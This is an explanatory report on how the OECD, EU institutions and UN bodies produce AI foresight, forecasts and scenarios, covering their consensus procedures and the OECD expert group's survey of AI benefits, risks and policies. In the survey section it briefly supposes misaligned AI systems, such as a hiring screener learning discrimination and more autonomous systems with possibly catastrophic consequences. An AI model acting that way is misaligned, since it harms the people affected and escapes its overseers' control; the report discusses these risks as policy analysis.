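# AI futures scenarios from the OECD, the EU and the United Nations

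## The bodies that study AI's future and the words they use

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), European Union institutions and two United Nations (UN) bodies publish studies of how artificial intelligence (AI) may develop and affect economies and societies. They write mainly for governments, which do not have to act on the studies. Some studies gather experts' expectations, some describe several possible futures, some use economic models, and some summarise published science. The OECD has held meetings on the subject since at least January 2022, when it ran a roundtable with MIT on AI in 2032, according to its *AI Futures* page. The UN set up its two bodies in 2023 and 2025.

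### The OECD

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them rich. Its Council oversees committees of national officials, and working parties under each committee take on narrower subjects. A permanent staff, the secretariat, does the daily research and drafting. The organisation's best-known work on AI is its 2019 AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on the subject.

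Two offices of the OECD secretariat share the work on AI's future. The Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies provides expertise in AI technology and policy. It runs the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website that tracks AI research, investment, policies and incidents, and it serves the Working Party on AI Governance, where most delegates are the officials responsible for AI policy in their own countries. The Strategic Foresight Unit, part of the Secretary-General's office, provides expertise in foresight methods and works on many subjects, including biotechnology. In the talk *Strategic Foresight in Geopolitics*, Kierzenkowski (2026), the unit's senior counsellor, listed its priorities: improving foresight inside the OECD, helping governments that want to build their own, and giving foresight a place in global policy debates.

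In July 2023 the two offices started the Expert Group on AI Futures to bring in outside knowledge. Its co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. In a concept note, the OECD asked the group to identify milestones in advanced AI, weigh medium- and long-term benefits and risks, and suggest policies. It also asked the group to consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the note describes as AI that could exceed human intelligence across a broad spectrum of activities. The group was to meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify the speaker.

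The group held five official meetings in its first year and grew to more than 65 members, according to the OECD (2024) summary of the fifth meeting. Several members found it hard to contribute properly in a meeting of that size, and the group did much of its work through a questionnaire and comments on drafts. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) shows that members were already discussing early survey results in September 2023. The final report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (OECD, 2024), came out on 14 November 2024, and the group met the same day to decide what to do next. According to the OECD (2025) summary of that meeting, participants thought their comparative advantage lay in scenarios of what AI systems may be able to do and what that may mean for particular sectors. A paper on AI capabilities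 in 2030 followed in February 2026.

By then, more countries were involved in the OECD's AI work. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate initiative of fourteen countries and the European Union. In July 2024, at a summit in New Delhi, it joined forces with the OECD and kept its own name. *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (OECD, 2024) proposed the arrangement partly to lower costs and reduce duplication, and put OECD and GPAI countries on an equal footing. The partnership started with 44 countries (OECD, 2024) and now has 46, plus the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Ministers set the direction in a Council, a Plenary of members meets twice a year to approve the work programme, and more than 500 specialists make up the expert community.

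The merger allowed countries outside the OECD to comment on drafts. Delegations from Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, for example, commented on the 2026 scenarios paper. The partnership is still far from global, since China is not a member and Senegal is the only African country in it.

The OECD also presents scenarios directly to governments. Its Global Strategy Group met for a day and a half in October 2024, with Canada and Greece as co-chairs, and discussed a set of scenarios for global AI governance (OECD, 2024). Businesses, trade unions and non-member countries took part in the first half. OECD members then met to discuss what the scenarios implied for the organisation itself.

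### The European Union

The EU has no single office equivalent to the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), an OECD guide for senior officials, found that several EU institutions shared the work, with a common steering committee to coordinate them. It therefore helps to check which institution published any "EU scenario".

Two of the publishers advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws. The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's scientific service. Its researchers work on questions from the Commission's policy departments, and it has a centre for foresight methods. The Scientific Advice Mechanism is more separate from the administration. A small group of chief scientific advisors gives the Commission independent recommendations, and a consortium of European academies reviews the evidence for them.

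The European Parliamentary Research Service writes briefings and studies for members of the European Parliament from all parties. It also staffs the Parliament's technology-assessment panel, the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, which still goes by its older initials, STOA. Members of Parliament sit on the panel and choose its topics, and outside researchers write many of its studies.

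The European Economic and Social Committee represents employers, workers and other civil-society organisations, and gives lawmakers non-binding opinions on EU proposals. Its interest in AI therefore focuses more on jobs and working conditions than on the technology. The OECD's Kierzenkowski gave the January 2026 talk at one of the committee's hearings.

The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System is a network that links the EU institutions' foresight staff. The OECD describes the network's main products as a report on global trends and a horizon-scanning project that looks for weak signals of change.

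### The United Nations

The UN has used two bodies in succession, with different jobs. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the first, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, for twelve months from 26 October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in their personal capacity, not as government representatives. The UN emphasizes how quickly they worked. They delivered an interim report in under two months, spent five months consulting more than 2,000 people, and wrote the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in under three months.

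The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a narrower task, which is to assess evidence and leave recommendations to others. Its mandate is stronger because it comes from the General Assembly, where every UN member state has a vote, and not from the Secretary-General alone. Governments promised such a panel in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at a UN summit in 2024, and the Assembly created it by resolution on 26 August 2025. According to the UN, the panel first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and scheduled the launch of its preliminary report for 1 July. Its 40 members also serve in their personal capacity.

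### Foresight, scenarios and forecasts

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to make better decisions now. An education ministry might use it, for example, to help decide how many programmers to train. The other terms name things people do as part of such a study or instead of it.

Its staff might start with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. They read research papers and job advertisements and notice that firms are hiring fewer beginners and that AI agents (AI systems that plan and act towards a goal, using tools and with little supervision) now finish tasks that used to take a programmer a day. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* defines horizon scanning as a search for opportunities as well as threats.

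The staff then write scenarios. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually without a probability. In one, agents write nearly all software by 2032 and a few people check it. In another, the agents have stopped improving, but software has still become cheaper, and the country needs more programmers than before. The ministry can test its training plan against both scenarios and look for a version that would do tolerably well in either.

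A forecast states what will happen or how likely it is. An example is "There is a 70% chance that advertised programming jobs in this country will fall below half their 2026 level by the end of 2029." After 2029, anyone can count the advertisements and score the forecast.

A common way to do so is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over N forecasts the score is the average

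(1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

with pᵢ for each probability and oᵢ for each outcome. Lower is better. If the jobs disappear, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If they do not, it scores 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25, so a forecaster who does worse than that over many questions would have done better to admit ignorance. One question proves little, since an event with a 30% chance does happen fairly often.

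The ministry's scenarios can't be scored because they give no probability to put into the formula. One reader may think the first scenario has an 80% chance and another may give it 10%, and both have read the document correctly. If that future arrives, the first reader scores 0.04 and the second 0.81, but the document itself has no score. Adding numbers to the descriptions doesn't help much. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which contains the OECD's capability scenarios, gives each future a level on nine scales of AI ability. In 2030 readers will be able to tell which description came closest, but a close match would not show that Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues had expected it. A future outside all the descriptions would not strictly refute the scenarios either, since the researchers say that their set is not exhaustive.

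The OECD's defence is that scenarios are meant to widen the range of developments that officials consider, not to predict the future correctly. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reproduces this account of foresight. Hobbs and colleagues add that the uncertainty about AI is too great to assign probabilities. This argument has some merit, because a probability without good grounds can mislead more than giving none. But a ministry with one budget still has to weight the scenarios when it decides how much to spend on each. If the experts decline to provide weights, officials will choose their own, probably without writing them down.

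OECD texts differ on whether forecasting is part of foresight. The 2019 guide separates the two, saying that a forecaster tries to predict a single correct future. OECD OPSI's *Futures and foresight*, from the organisation's public-sector innovation team, similarly objects that forecasts project the future in a linear way. Both objections apply to a trend line with no margin of error, but not to a probability, which spreads belief over more than one outcome and can allow for sudden breaks. Perset and colleagues, by contrast, count expert surveys that produce AI timelines among foresight methods.

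The Strategic Foresight Unit has tried both approaches. In 2024 it hired Hypermind, a forecasting company, to put probabilities on some of the benefits and risks that the Expert Group on AI Futures had identified. Kierzenkowski told the group that June that the plan was to compare the experts' estimates with those of "superforecasters", people with a good forecasting record who need not know much about AI. The method was new to the OECD, which called it experimental. According to Hypermind's *Passionate about crowd forecasting and collective intelligence*, the published results combined the forecasts of its best human forecasters with those of an AI system.

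The OECD also has a permanent horizon-scanning tool, the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses machine learning to find and classify press reports of harm, or near harm, from AI systems. Its main weakness, which Perset and colleagues admit, is that it relies on media reports, so its data are probably incomplete and may not be representative.

### The main exercises

The OECD and UN exercises below differ most in their time horizons and in what participants were asked to do.

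| Body | Date | Method | Time horizon | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Expert Group on AI Futures | Survey in 2023, report in November 2024 | Survey of members, discussion, literature review | Medium to long term | More than 65 members by June 2024 |
| OECD Strategic Foresight Unit, with Hypermind | 2024 | Probability forecasts | 2030 | Hypermind's forecasters and an AI system |
| UN High-level Advisory Body | 2024 | Expert survey | 18 months | 348 experts |
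| OECD Strategic Foresight Unit and AI division | February 2026, on evidence up to October 2025 | Scenarios from literature, interviews and trend extrapolation | 2030 | 9 experts in interviews, then review by the Expert Group |
| UN Scientific Panel | July 2026 (preliminary report) | Assessment of published evidence | Evidence to date | 40 members |

The numbers in the last column measure different things. An expert who answers a questionnaire may spend fifteen minutes on it, while a panel member puts their name to a whole report. None of the bodies drew a random sample. Hobbs and colleagues chose their nine interviewees for deep knowledge of computer science or robotics, which suits a paper on what AI systems will be able to do but would be much less suitable for one on wages.

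Some of the same people also have several roles in this work. Russell co-chairs the Expert Group, gave one of the nine interviews, and belongs to the group that reviewed the resulting paper. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, gave another interview. He had earlier presented to the group a draft of the international report on the safety of advanced AI that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and that report's writing team later advised Hobbs and colleagues. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes agreement between two of these exercises weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

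## How an intergovernmental report is drafted and agreed

An intergovernmental report begins with a mandate, a written request that sets the subject and often a deadline. Officials choose experts, a small group writes the text, a larger group comments on it, and someone decides when it is ready and whose views it represents. Governments can intervene at any stage. The OECD let them comment on its 2026 scenarios, while the UN gave them a say in who sat on its Scientific Panel but not in what the Panel wrote.

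### Mandates and members

At the OECD, national officials help set the questions. When the Expert Group on AI Futures first met in 2023, its members discussed a proposed vision for the group that already reflected feedback from the Working Party on AI Governance, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). No members were appointed to work on the 2026 scenarios. Six people from the secretariat signed the paper and found outside experts themselves.

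The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI started more formally. Under its terms of reference, printed in its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Secretary-General was to choose 38 members and a member secretary from governments' nominations and a public call. They were to come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The co-chairs were James Manyika, a Google executive, and Carme Artigas, who was Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI when the body started work. The terms, set before anyone had joined, also invited recommendations on a new international agency for AI.

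The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets tighter rules for the Scientific Panel. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and keep doing so if the Assembly appoints them. The Assembly also limited the Panel's work to non-military AI.

The UN advertised the places for five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. That is about 65 for each place. The selectors looked for expertise first, then for a mix of disciplines, regions and genders. They also gave "due consideration" to candidates whom governments had nominated. The UN doesn't say how it weighted these criteria, so an outsider can't tell how much a nomination helped.

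The Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 nominees in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations meeting record. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 member states did not vote. The nominees included two Americans. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke counts four nominees whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. Oweke had earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

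### Drafting and comments

Hamish Hobbs of the Strategic Foresight Unit drafted the OECD scenarios with five co-authors, and senior managers gave strategic direction. Hobbs and colleagues thank nine delegations for comments, six of them from OECD countries. The acknowledgements don't record what the delegations asked for or whether the drafters agreed.

The OECD's 2024 report on AI futures went through a more formal check. According to the OECD (2024) summary of the Expert Group's fifth meeting, members of the group commented on the draft, the secretariat incorporated their comments, and the Working Party on AI Governance then reviewed it before publication. The officials whose feedback had shaped the group's aims therefore also saw the text before the public did. A review doesn't give those officials a veto, but the secretariat depends on them for its next mandate and so has reason to take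 their objections seriously.

The Advisory Body's consultations in 2024 included 19 "deep dives" on subjects such as agriculture and faith, and it or its staff took part in meetings in Davos, Moscow and elsewhere. A small donor-funded secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy supported the work. The envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was also one of the Advisory Body's 39 members. He now coordinates the secretariat of the Scientific Panel, but could not be a member of the Panel because he is a UN employee.

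The Panel worked much faster. It first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Nine rapporteurs came from UN agencies and departments. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and they answer to the Panel on substance and to the university on administration. Wider consultation with outside experts is due after the preliminary report, whereas scientific assessments usually consult before they publish.

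Neither the United Nations nor governments review or approve the Panel's findings, but the Panel's staffing has drawn criticism. Oweke reports that governments had not wanted to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which now coordinates it. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls for a firewall between that office and the scientific work because the office has its own policy mandate. Neither piece gives an example of staff altering a finding.

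### Three rules of agreement

In UN diplomacy, consensus normally means that a text passes without a vote because no state objects. The Assembly created the Panel this way, but none of the three reports followed that rule.

Judging by the disclaimer, only the authors had to agree on the OECD scenarios. The scenarios appear in a working paper, a format for presenting preliminary results or research in progress to stimulate discussion. Hobbs and colleagues ask readers not to report the paper as the official view of the OECD or of its member countries. Writing "the OECD expects" would therefore misattribute the scenarios, even though the organisation's name is on the cover. This arrangement also let the authors call both a standstill and superintelligence plausible by 2030 without asking 46 countries to endorse either.

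The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI describes its report as a "majority consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It does not define the term, which could mean that anywhere from 20 to 38 of the 39 members agreed. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings and recommendations, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

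The Panel's disclaimer has the same odd phrase, which suggests that somebody copied it. The term is now "broad consensus", again without a threshold. The Assembly had set no voting rule, and Oweke writes that governments adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles. This left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write the procedures themselves. Tucker and colleagues criticise the preliminary report for not explaining how members settled its content when they disagreed. One of these critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the Advisory Body, whose report does not explain this either.

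Without a threshold for agreement, a reader cannot tell how widely the members support any one sentence. If each of the 40 members rejected two sentences, and no two members rejected the same one, 80 sentences would each have one opponent and 39 supporters, which is very strong agreement. The same disclaimer would also cover a report in which 19 members rejected the most important sentence. The difference matters a good deal to a minister deciding how far to rely on that sentence.

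### What agreement can do to a text

A contested claim is less likely to survive under a stricter decision rule. Suppose that all 40 members must accept each sentence, and that each member independently has a 98% chance of accepting a given one. The sentence would then pass with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Under simple majority, it would be almost certain to pass. In practice, members do not decide independently. They discuss a sentence and reword it until the last objector accepts it, so it is more likely to lose precision than to be rejected.

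Probabilities are especially hard to agree on. If three experts put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 10% and 40%, they won't settle on one number. They could publish the whole range, which would not help a government much, or write that the disaster "may" happen, which all three already believed.

Rankings have a further problem, familiar from voting theory: a majority vote may not produce a consistent order. For example, one expert might rank job losses first, disinformation second and cyberattacks third. Another might rank disinformation first, cyberattacks second and job losses third, and a third might rank cyberattacks first, job losses second and disinformation third. Two of the three then place job losses above disinformation, two place disinformation above cyberattacks, and two place cyberattacks above job losses. No ranking fits all three majorities, but all three experts can sign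 an unordered list of the same risks.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability. It covers "some of the most pressing" risks and opportunities without explaining how it chose them. The UN's Advisory Body published scores for 14 areas of harm, but they came from a survey of outside experts, so its members did not have to agree on them. It declined to recommend an international AI agency for the time being and listed functions that a future agency could have.

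None of this proves that the need to agree produced the wording. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI attributes its modest proposals to the practical difficulty of building large international institutions. The Assembly excluded military AI from the Panel's remit. The OECD scenarios also have no probabilities, although no committee had to agree on them, because the uncertainty was considered too great.

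There is also evidence against the theory. Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel gives prominence to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and catastrophic risk, while the everyday harms of existing systems get much less attention. If agreement reliably removed contested claims, claims about catastrophe should have been among the first removed. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the emphasis reflects the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. If so, the choice of members may have shaped the report more than the rule for reaching agreement. Tucker and colleagues ask the Panel to publish records of its members' deliberations, which could help settle the question.

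### What the climate panel's record adds

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, has a much longer record. Its sixth assessment took from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*). Scientists write the full reports. Government delegates then review the summaries for policymakers line by line and must agree on the text.

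In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared earlier projections with later observations. They found that scientists had underestimated several key features of global warming, particularly in IPCC assessments, and that overestimates were less common. They called the tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it mainly to the professional norms of science, such as restraint and scepticism, rather than to government pressure or the consensus rule. These norms make an alarming mistake more embarrassing than a reassuring one.

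In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, excluding any future rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets. It warned that the top figure was not an upper limit, but people often repeat a range without its caveats. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and IPCC documents to study why the IPCC's authors offered no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet. It attributes the omission partly to new evidence, which had made them less certain, and partly to how the IPCC had selected people and divided them into writing groups.

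These findings about climate reports do not apply directly to AI. Governments do not approve the Scientific Panel's text, so line-by-line approval cannot have affected it, whatever its effect on climate summaries. Scientific restraint may well affect AI assessments, but nobody has yet tested this as Brysse and colleagues did for climate, and the first reports are too recent to allow much of a test. The IPCC also shows that a report agreed by consensus can include probabilities. It uses a fixed scale on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and governments accept summaries containing such terms.

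Delay is a more certain source of understatement than softened wording. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Hobbs and colleagues published about four months after their cut-off for evidence. On that trend, the tasks would have become roughly one and a half to two times as long by then. An IPCC cycle of six or seven years would be far too slow for this subject. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* also calls for faster reporting in fields such as AI.

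The best argument for agreement is that governments which distrust each other can still use the same document if they have all accepted it. Buck and colleagues describe producing a "politically legitimized consensus" as a core function of the IPCC, and note that negotiators at the UN climate talks do not usually question its agreed summaries. A bolder text by a few scientists might be more accurate but have less effect, because any delegation that disliked it could dismiss it as somebody else's opinion.

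This argument supports the IPCC's procedure better than the Panel's. Climate negotiators find the summaries hard to disown because their own governments approved them, whereas the Panel's members agreed only on their own behalf. A government can accept that its nationals sat on the Panel and still reject every finding, and the United States voted against even the appointments. The Panel has a weaker kind of legitimacy, which comes from an open call, members from every region and a large majority in the Assembly.

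Oweke describes the underlying problem as balancing scientific credibility with political legitimacy. Too much government involvement damages credibility, and complete isolation makes the findings irrelevant to policy. That seems right, but the two goals do not always conflict. A published rule for handling disagreement would help with both, because scientists could see how the Panel weighed the evidence and governments could check that nobody had quietly dropped the views of their region's experts.

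### Keeping disagreement visible

A working model existed before the UN created its Panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the report that followed the Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN Panel, chaired that report. Countries at the summit nominated an advisory panel to comment on drafts. The chair first sought consensus among the advisory panel's members but made the final decision on wording if they could not agree, so no country could block the report. Members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

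Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed a more political version while the UN was still negotiating the panel. Fifteen to twenty experts without direct ties to government or industry would write the annual report and include every credible position on an issue. A council of 40 member states would then consider it. Any state could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes.

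The footnotes are the better part of this design because they show readers exactly who objects to what without requiring the experts to give anything up. The power to amend is riskier, since 27 governments could rewrite a finding that the evidence supported. Morse and colleagues accept some political influence because they expect government support to increase a report's effect on policy. The Assembly, by contrast, created no council of states.

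Individual countries could also do more of the work. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes a system in which governments collect and analyse most of the data and the UN collates their reports, as the World Health Organization does for epidemic risks. This would make differences between countries easy to see, but each government would be assessing its own work.

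Tucker and colleagues want the existing Panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it treats minority positions, release meeting summaries and responses to expert feedback, and present competing scientific views with a stated level of confidence in each. The Panel could do all of this without anyone's permission. Their proposals for pooled funding and a separate secretariat would require action by the member states and the UN Secretariat. The Assembly may take up the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

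## The OECD expert group's survey of future benefits, risks and policies

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures spent much of its first year surveying its own members, who rated a long list of possible benefits, risks and policies. The secretariat used their answers to build scenarios and prepare the November 2024 report.

At its first meeting, in July 2023, the group had 54 experts, about a third of them women, from at least 21 countries. The OECD list of participants includes people who often disagree. Some worked for AI developers such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. Others came from organisations concerned with catastrophic risks, such as the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, or with rights and corporate power, such as Access Now and the AI Now Institute. Members already disagreed about the prospects for AGI and how much time the group should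 spend on it. They agreed not to force a consensus and wanted the group's publications to respect their differences.

### Rating 131 items

The secretariat drew up a first list of risks, benefits and "solutions" from its own research and earlier meetings with experts. The OECD had already held a small closed workshop on future AI risks, as part of an initiative on global existential risks (OECD, 2023). Members of the new expert group then suggested and checked items in writing. The resulting list had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions, which the OECD later called policy options. The survey opened in August 2023.

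Members gave each item two scores from 0 to 10. The first was for how important it is that governments focus on the item. The OECD told members to weigh both the size of the possible effects and their probability. A 2 meant marginal importance, a 6 meant important but not among the most important issues, an 8 meant among the most important, and a 10 meant "the most important issue".

The other score was for actionability. Members had to assume political will existed and judge how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, preferably over the next 10 to 20 years. A 0 meant governments could do nothing meaningful, even together. A 10 meant those countries alone could almost certainly remove nearly all of a risk, secure a benefit or put a policy into effect.

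The secretariat also calculated the variance of the scores for each item, which is their average squared distance from the mean, to measure how much members disagreed. A risk has a mean score of 6 whether ten members all give it 6 or five give it 2 and five give it 10, but the variance is 0 in the first case and 16 in the second.

The two scores placed each item in one of four categories:

| | Low actionability | High actionability |
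|---|---|---|
| **High importance** | Heightened attention needed | Policy opportunities |
| **Low importance** | Not high priority | Nice to haves |

"Policy opportunities" was originally called "low-hanging fruit", and "not high priority" was called "not worth it". Members said a low actionability score meant that a problem was hard to act on, and they were concerned that readers would take it to mean that governments should ignore the problem.

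Neither the meeting summaries nor the abstract of the 2024 report gives the number of respondents or the scores. Judging by the group's size, at most about 54 to 65 people responded. Answers were still arriving when members discussed the early results in September 2023, so the OECD left the figures out of its summary and promised final results in two later reports.

By June 2024 the list had shrunk to 125 items: 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options. The OECD summary of that month's meeting does not identify the items the secretariat had merged or dropped. The draft report kept ten of each, or about 26% of the risks, 48% of the benefits and 15% of the policies. The summary calls these the "most important" items, which suggests that they were chosen by their importance score, but it doesn't say whether actionability, disagreement or later discussion also counted.

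### The three lists of ten

*AI's potential futures*, the OECD's summary of the report for general readers, numbers the items as follows but does not say that the numbers are ranks.

| | Benefits | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster scientific breakthroughs | Sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| 2 | Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Limits or bans on harmful uses |
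| 3 | Less poverty and inequality | Competitive races | Disclosure of how developers build and test AI |
| 4 | Progress on global problems such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
| 5 | Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Action against competitive races |
| 6 | Better production and distribution of information | Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Investment in AI safety research |
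| 7 | Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Preparation of workers for disruption |
| 8 | Better jobs | Governments' inability to keep up | A stronger civil society |
| 9 | More powerful citizens and civil society | Opacity and weak accountability | Prevention of excessive power concentration |
| 10 | Transparent and accountable institutions | Greater inequality | Support for specific benefits |

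Three of the risks are central to debates about advanced AI: racing between developers (risk 3), alignment failures (risk 4) and concentration of power (risk 5). Under the matching policies, governments would agree on safety standards to limit racing (policy 5), fund safety research, including on alignment (policy 6), and protect competition and support public alternatives to prevent a concentration of power (policy 9).

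The OECD illustrates misalignment with an AI system that screens job applications and learns discrimination from past decisions. It warns that misalignment could become more harmful as AI systems gain autonomy, with "possible catastrophic consequences". Loss of control has no separate entry. The entry on power cites experts who fear that control of key AI systems could lead to mass surveillance, subjugation or authoritarian rule.

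The OECD paper's abstract lists five of the ten risks, including cyberattacks and concentration of power, but omits misalignment and racing. DataGuidance's *International*, a news item for compliance professionals, includes misalignment and racing but leaves out concentration of power and inequality.

The benefits also include some extreme possibilities. For economic growth, the OECD cites estimates ranging from a 1–7% rise in world GDP by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over several decades if someone builds AGI. Most of the policies are meant to prevent harm or determine who pays for it, and only the tenth mainly promotes particular benefits.

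### How racing became a recommendation

The group used its survey ratings to develop advice, including on the risk of racing. In September 2023, Hamish Hobbs presented a set of desirable and undesirable futures. He drew their themes from survey items that ranked in the top 20% for importance (about 26 of the 131) and in the top half for actionability. In one undesirable future, international competition leads to a "race to the bottom" on safety and ethics and prevents countries from agreeing on shared rules. The OECD summary does not include the survey items behind this future, so their exact wording and scores are unclear.

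The 2024 report extended the problem of racing from countries to companies. Developers in a competitive market may put speed before safety, test too little and release harmful systems. According to DataGuidance, the report refers to AI systems developed and deployed "with insufficient consideration of AI safety and trustworthiness". This describes the result of a race more than the race itself, and would apply equally to a careless developer with no competitors.

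The recommendation that governments work together on global safety standards is sensible, but the survey provides little evidence that it would work. Members rated what like-minded countries could do if political will existed. In a race, each government may want strict rules only if its rivals adopt them too, and some of those rivals are not like-minded. A high score for actionability would therefore mean only that the problem is solvable if governments are already willing to cooperate, which is the hardest part to achieve.

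One member told the September meeting that governments could regulate AI only if there was enough international collaboration to prevent "substitution effects", presumably meaning that developers or customers would otherwise move to countries with laxer rules. The same member listed technical capacity, legal power to impose penalties and public support as further conditions. The survey could have asked about each condition separately, although members already found it too long.

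### From the survey to scenarios of AI governance

Hobbs presented six desirable futures and six undesirable ones, many of them opposites. In the desirable futures, governments control high-risk models, researchers have good tools for making AI safe, countries cooperate on safety, many people share the benefits, rules prevent excessive concentration of power, and the public has strong democratic oversight. The undesirable futures include frequent misuse of AI by malicious actors.

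The rule for choosing these themes excluded anything that members considered very important but hard to act on, even though the secretariat had labelled such items as needing heightened attention. For example, if members thought that governments could do little about a fast loss of control, the rule would have kept it out of the scenarios however important they thought it was. The rule makes sense for a list of things to do next year, but less so for foresight, where people have time to look for responses that nobody has thought of yet.

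The secretariat planned to develop the futures into full scenarios for a meeting on 9 November 2023, where members would look for policies that would make the good ones more likely. Members asked for more detail about differences between countries, since the same technology could affect a rich democracy differently from a poor country with little say in global rules. They also argued over whether nuclear treaties were a useful model. One said that AI's harms, unlike those of nuclear weapons, are invisible, and others replied that radiation is invisible too.

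According to the OECD, Michael Schönstein, one of the co-chairs, told the Expert Group in November 2024 that these scenarios had been a "key input" to the October meeting of the more senior Global Strategy Group. That meeting discussed "Futures of Global AI Governance", a set of four scenarios that also drew on other OECD analysis and on consultations with scientists, companies, emerging economies and international organisations. It is therefore hard to tell how much came from the Expert Group.

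The four scenarios come from a two-by-two matrix, with safety and responsibility on one axis and inclusion and access on the other (OECD, 2024). In the ideal scenario, global governance achieves both and trustworthy AI benefits everyone. In two others, governance pursues one at the expense of the other, and in the worst it achieves neither. Each scenario also covers topics such as AI's effects on productivity, work and the environment, competition between companies, and the changing balance of power between countries.

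The matrix fits Hobbs's list quite well. Three of his six desirable futures concern safety, and the other three concern who gains from AI and who controls it. However, the OECD says it drew the two dimensions from the main strands of the global policy debate, and someone who had not seen the survey might well have chosen the same ones.

The matrix has a weakness as a test of policy. Scenarios are most useful to planners when they describe conditions that planners can't control, such as whether AI progress stalls. These four describe how well governments have managed AI, which is largely what the people at the meeting were there to discuss. The ideal scenario is obviously the best of the four, but the two middle scenarios raise a harder question about what to give up. A delegate could also learn something by asking how their own country would fare if the rest of the world chose badly.

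The matrix also omits a future in which governments do everything right but AI is still dangerous because researchers have not solved alignment. The ideal scenario includes trustworthy AI by definition. In this respect, the scenarios are about politics much more than technology. The Expert Group's later work on AI capabilities covers some of what they leave out.

### What the ratings can and cannot support

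The survey is most useful as evidence of what a mixed group could agree on. Members who disagreed about AGI showed particular agreement on controlling dangerous models and limiting concentrations of power. In discussion, they also seemed to agree that a complete ban on advanced AI would be harmful and that more controlled releases might help. A government looking for policies that divide experts less than most could reasonably start with these areas of agreement.

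The importance score combines how likely something is with how bad it would be, so nobody can convert the ratings into probabilities. If a member multiplied the two, a 50% chance of 2 units of harm and a 1% chance of 100 units would both come to 1. The first might be widespread fraud and the second a disaster that kills many people. They call for different policies, because a government can learn from repeated frauds and adjust its rules, but it may not get a second chance after a disaster. The OECD ran a separate forecasting exercise with Hypermind to try to supply the missing probabilities.

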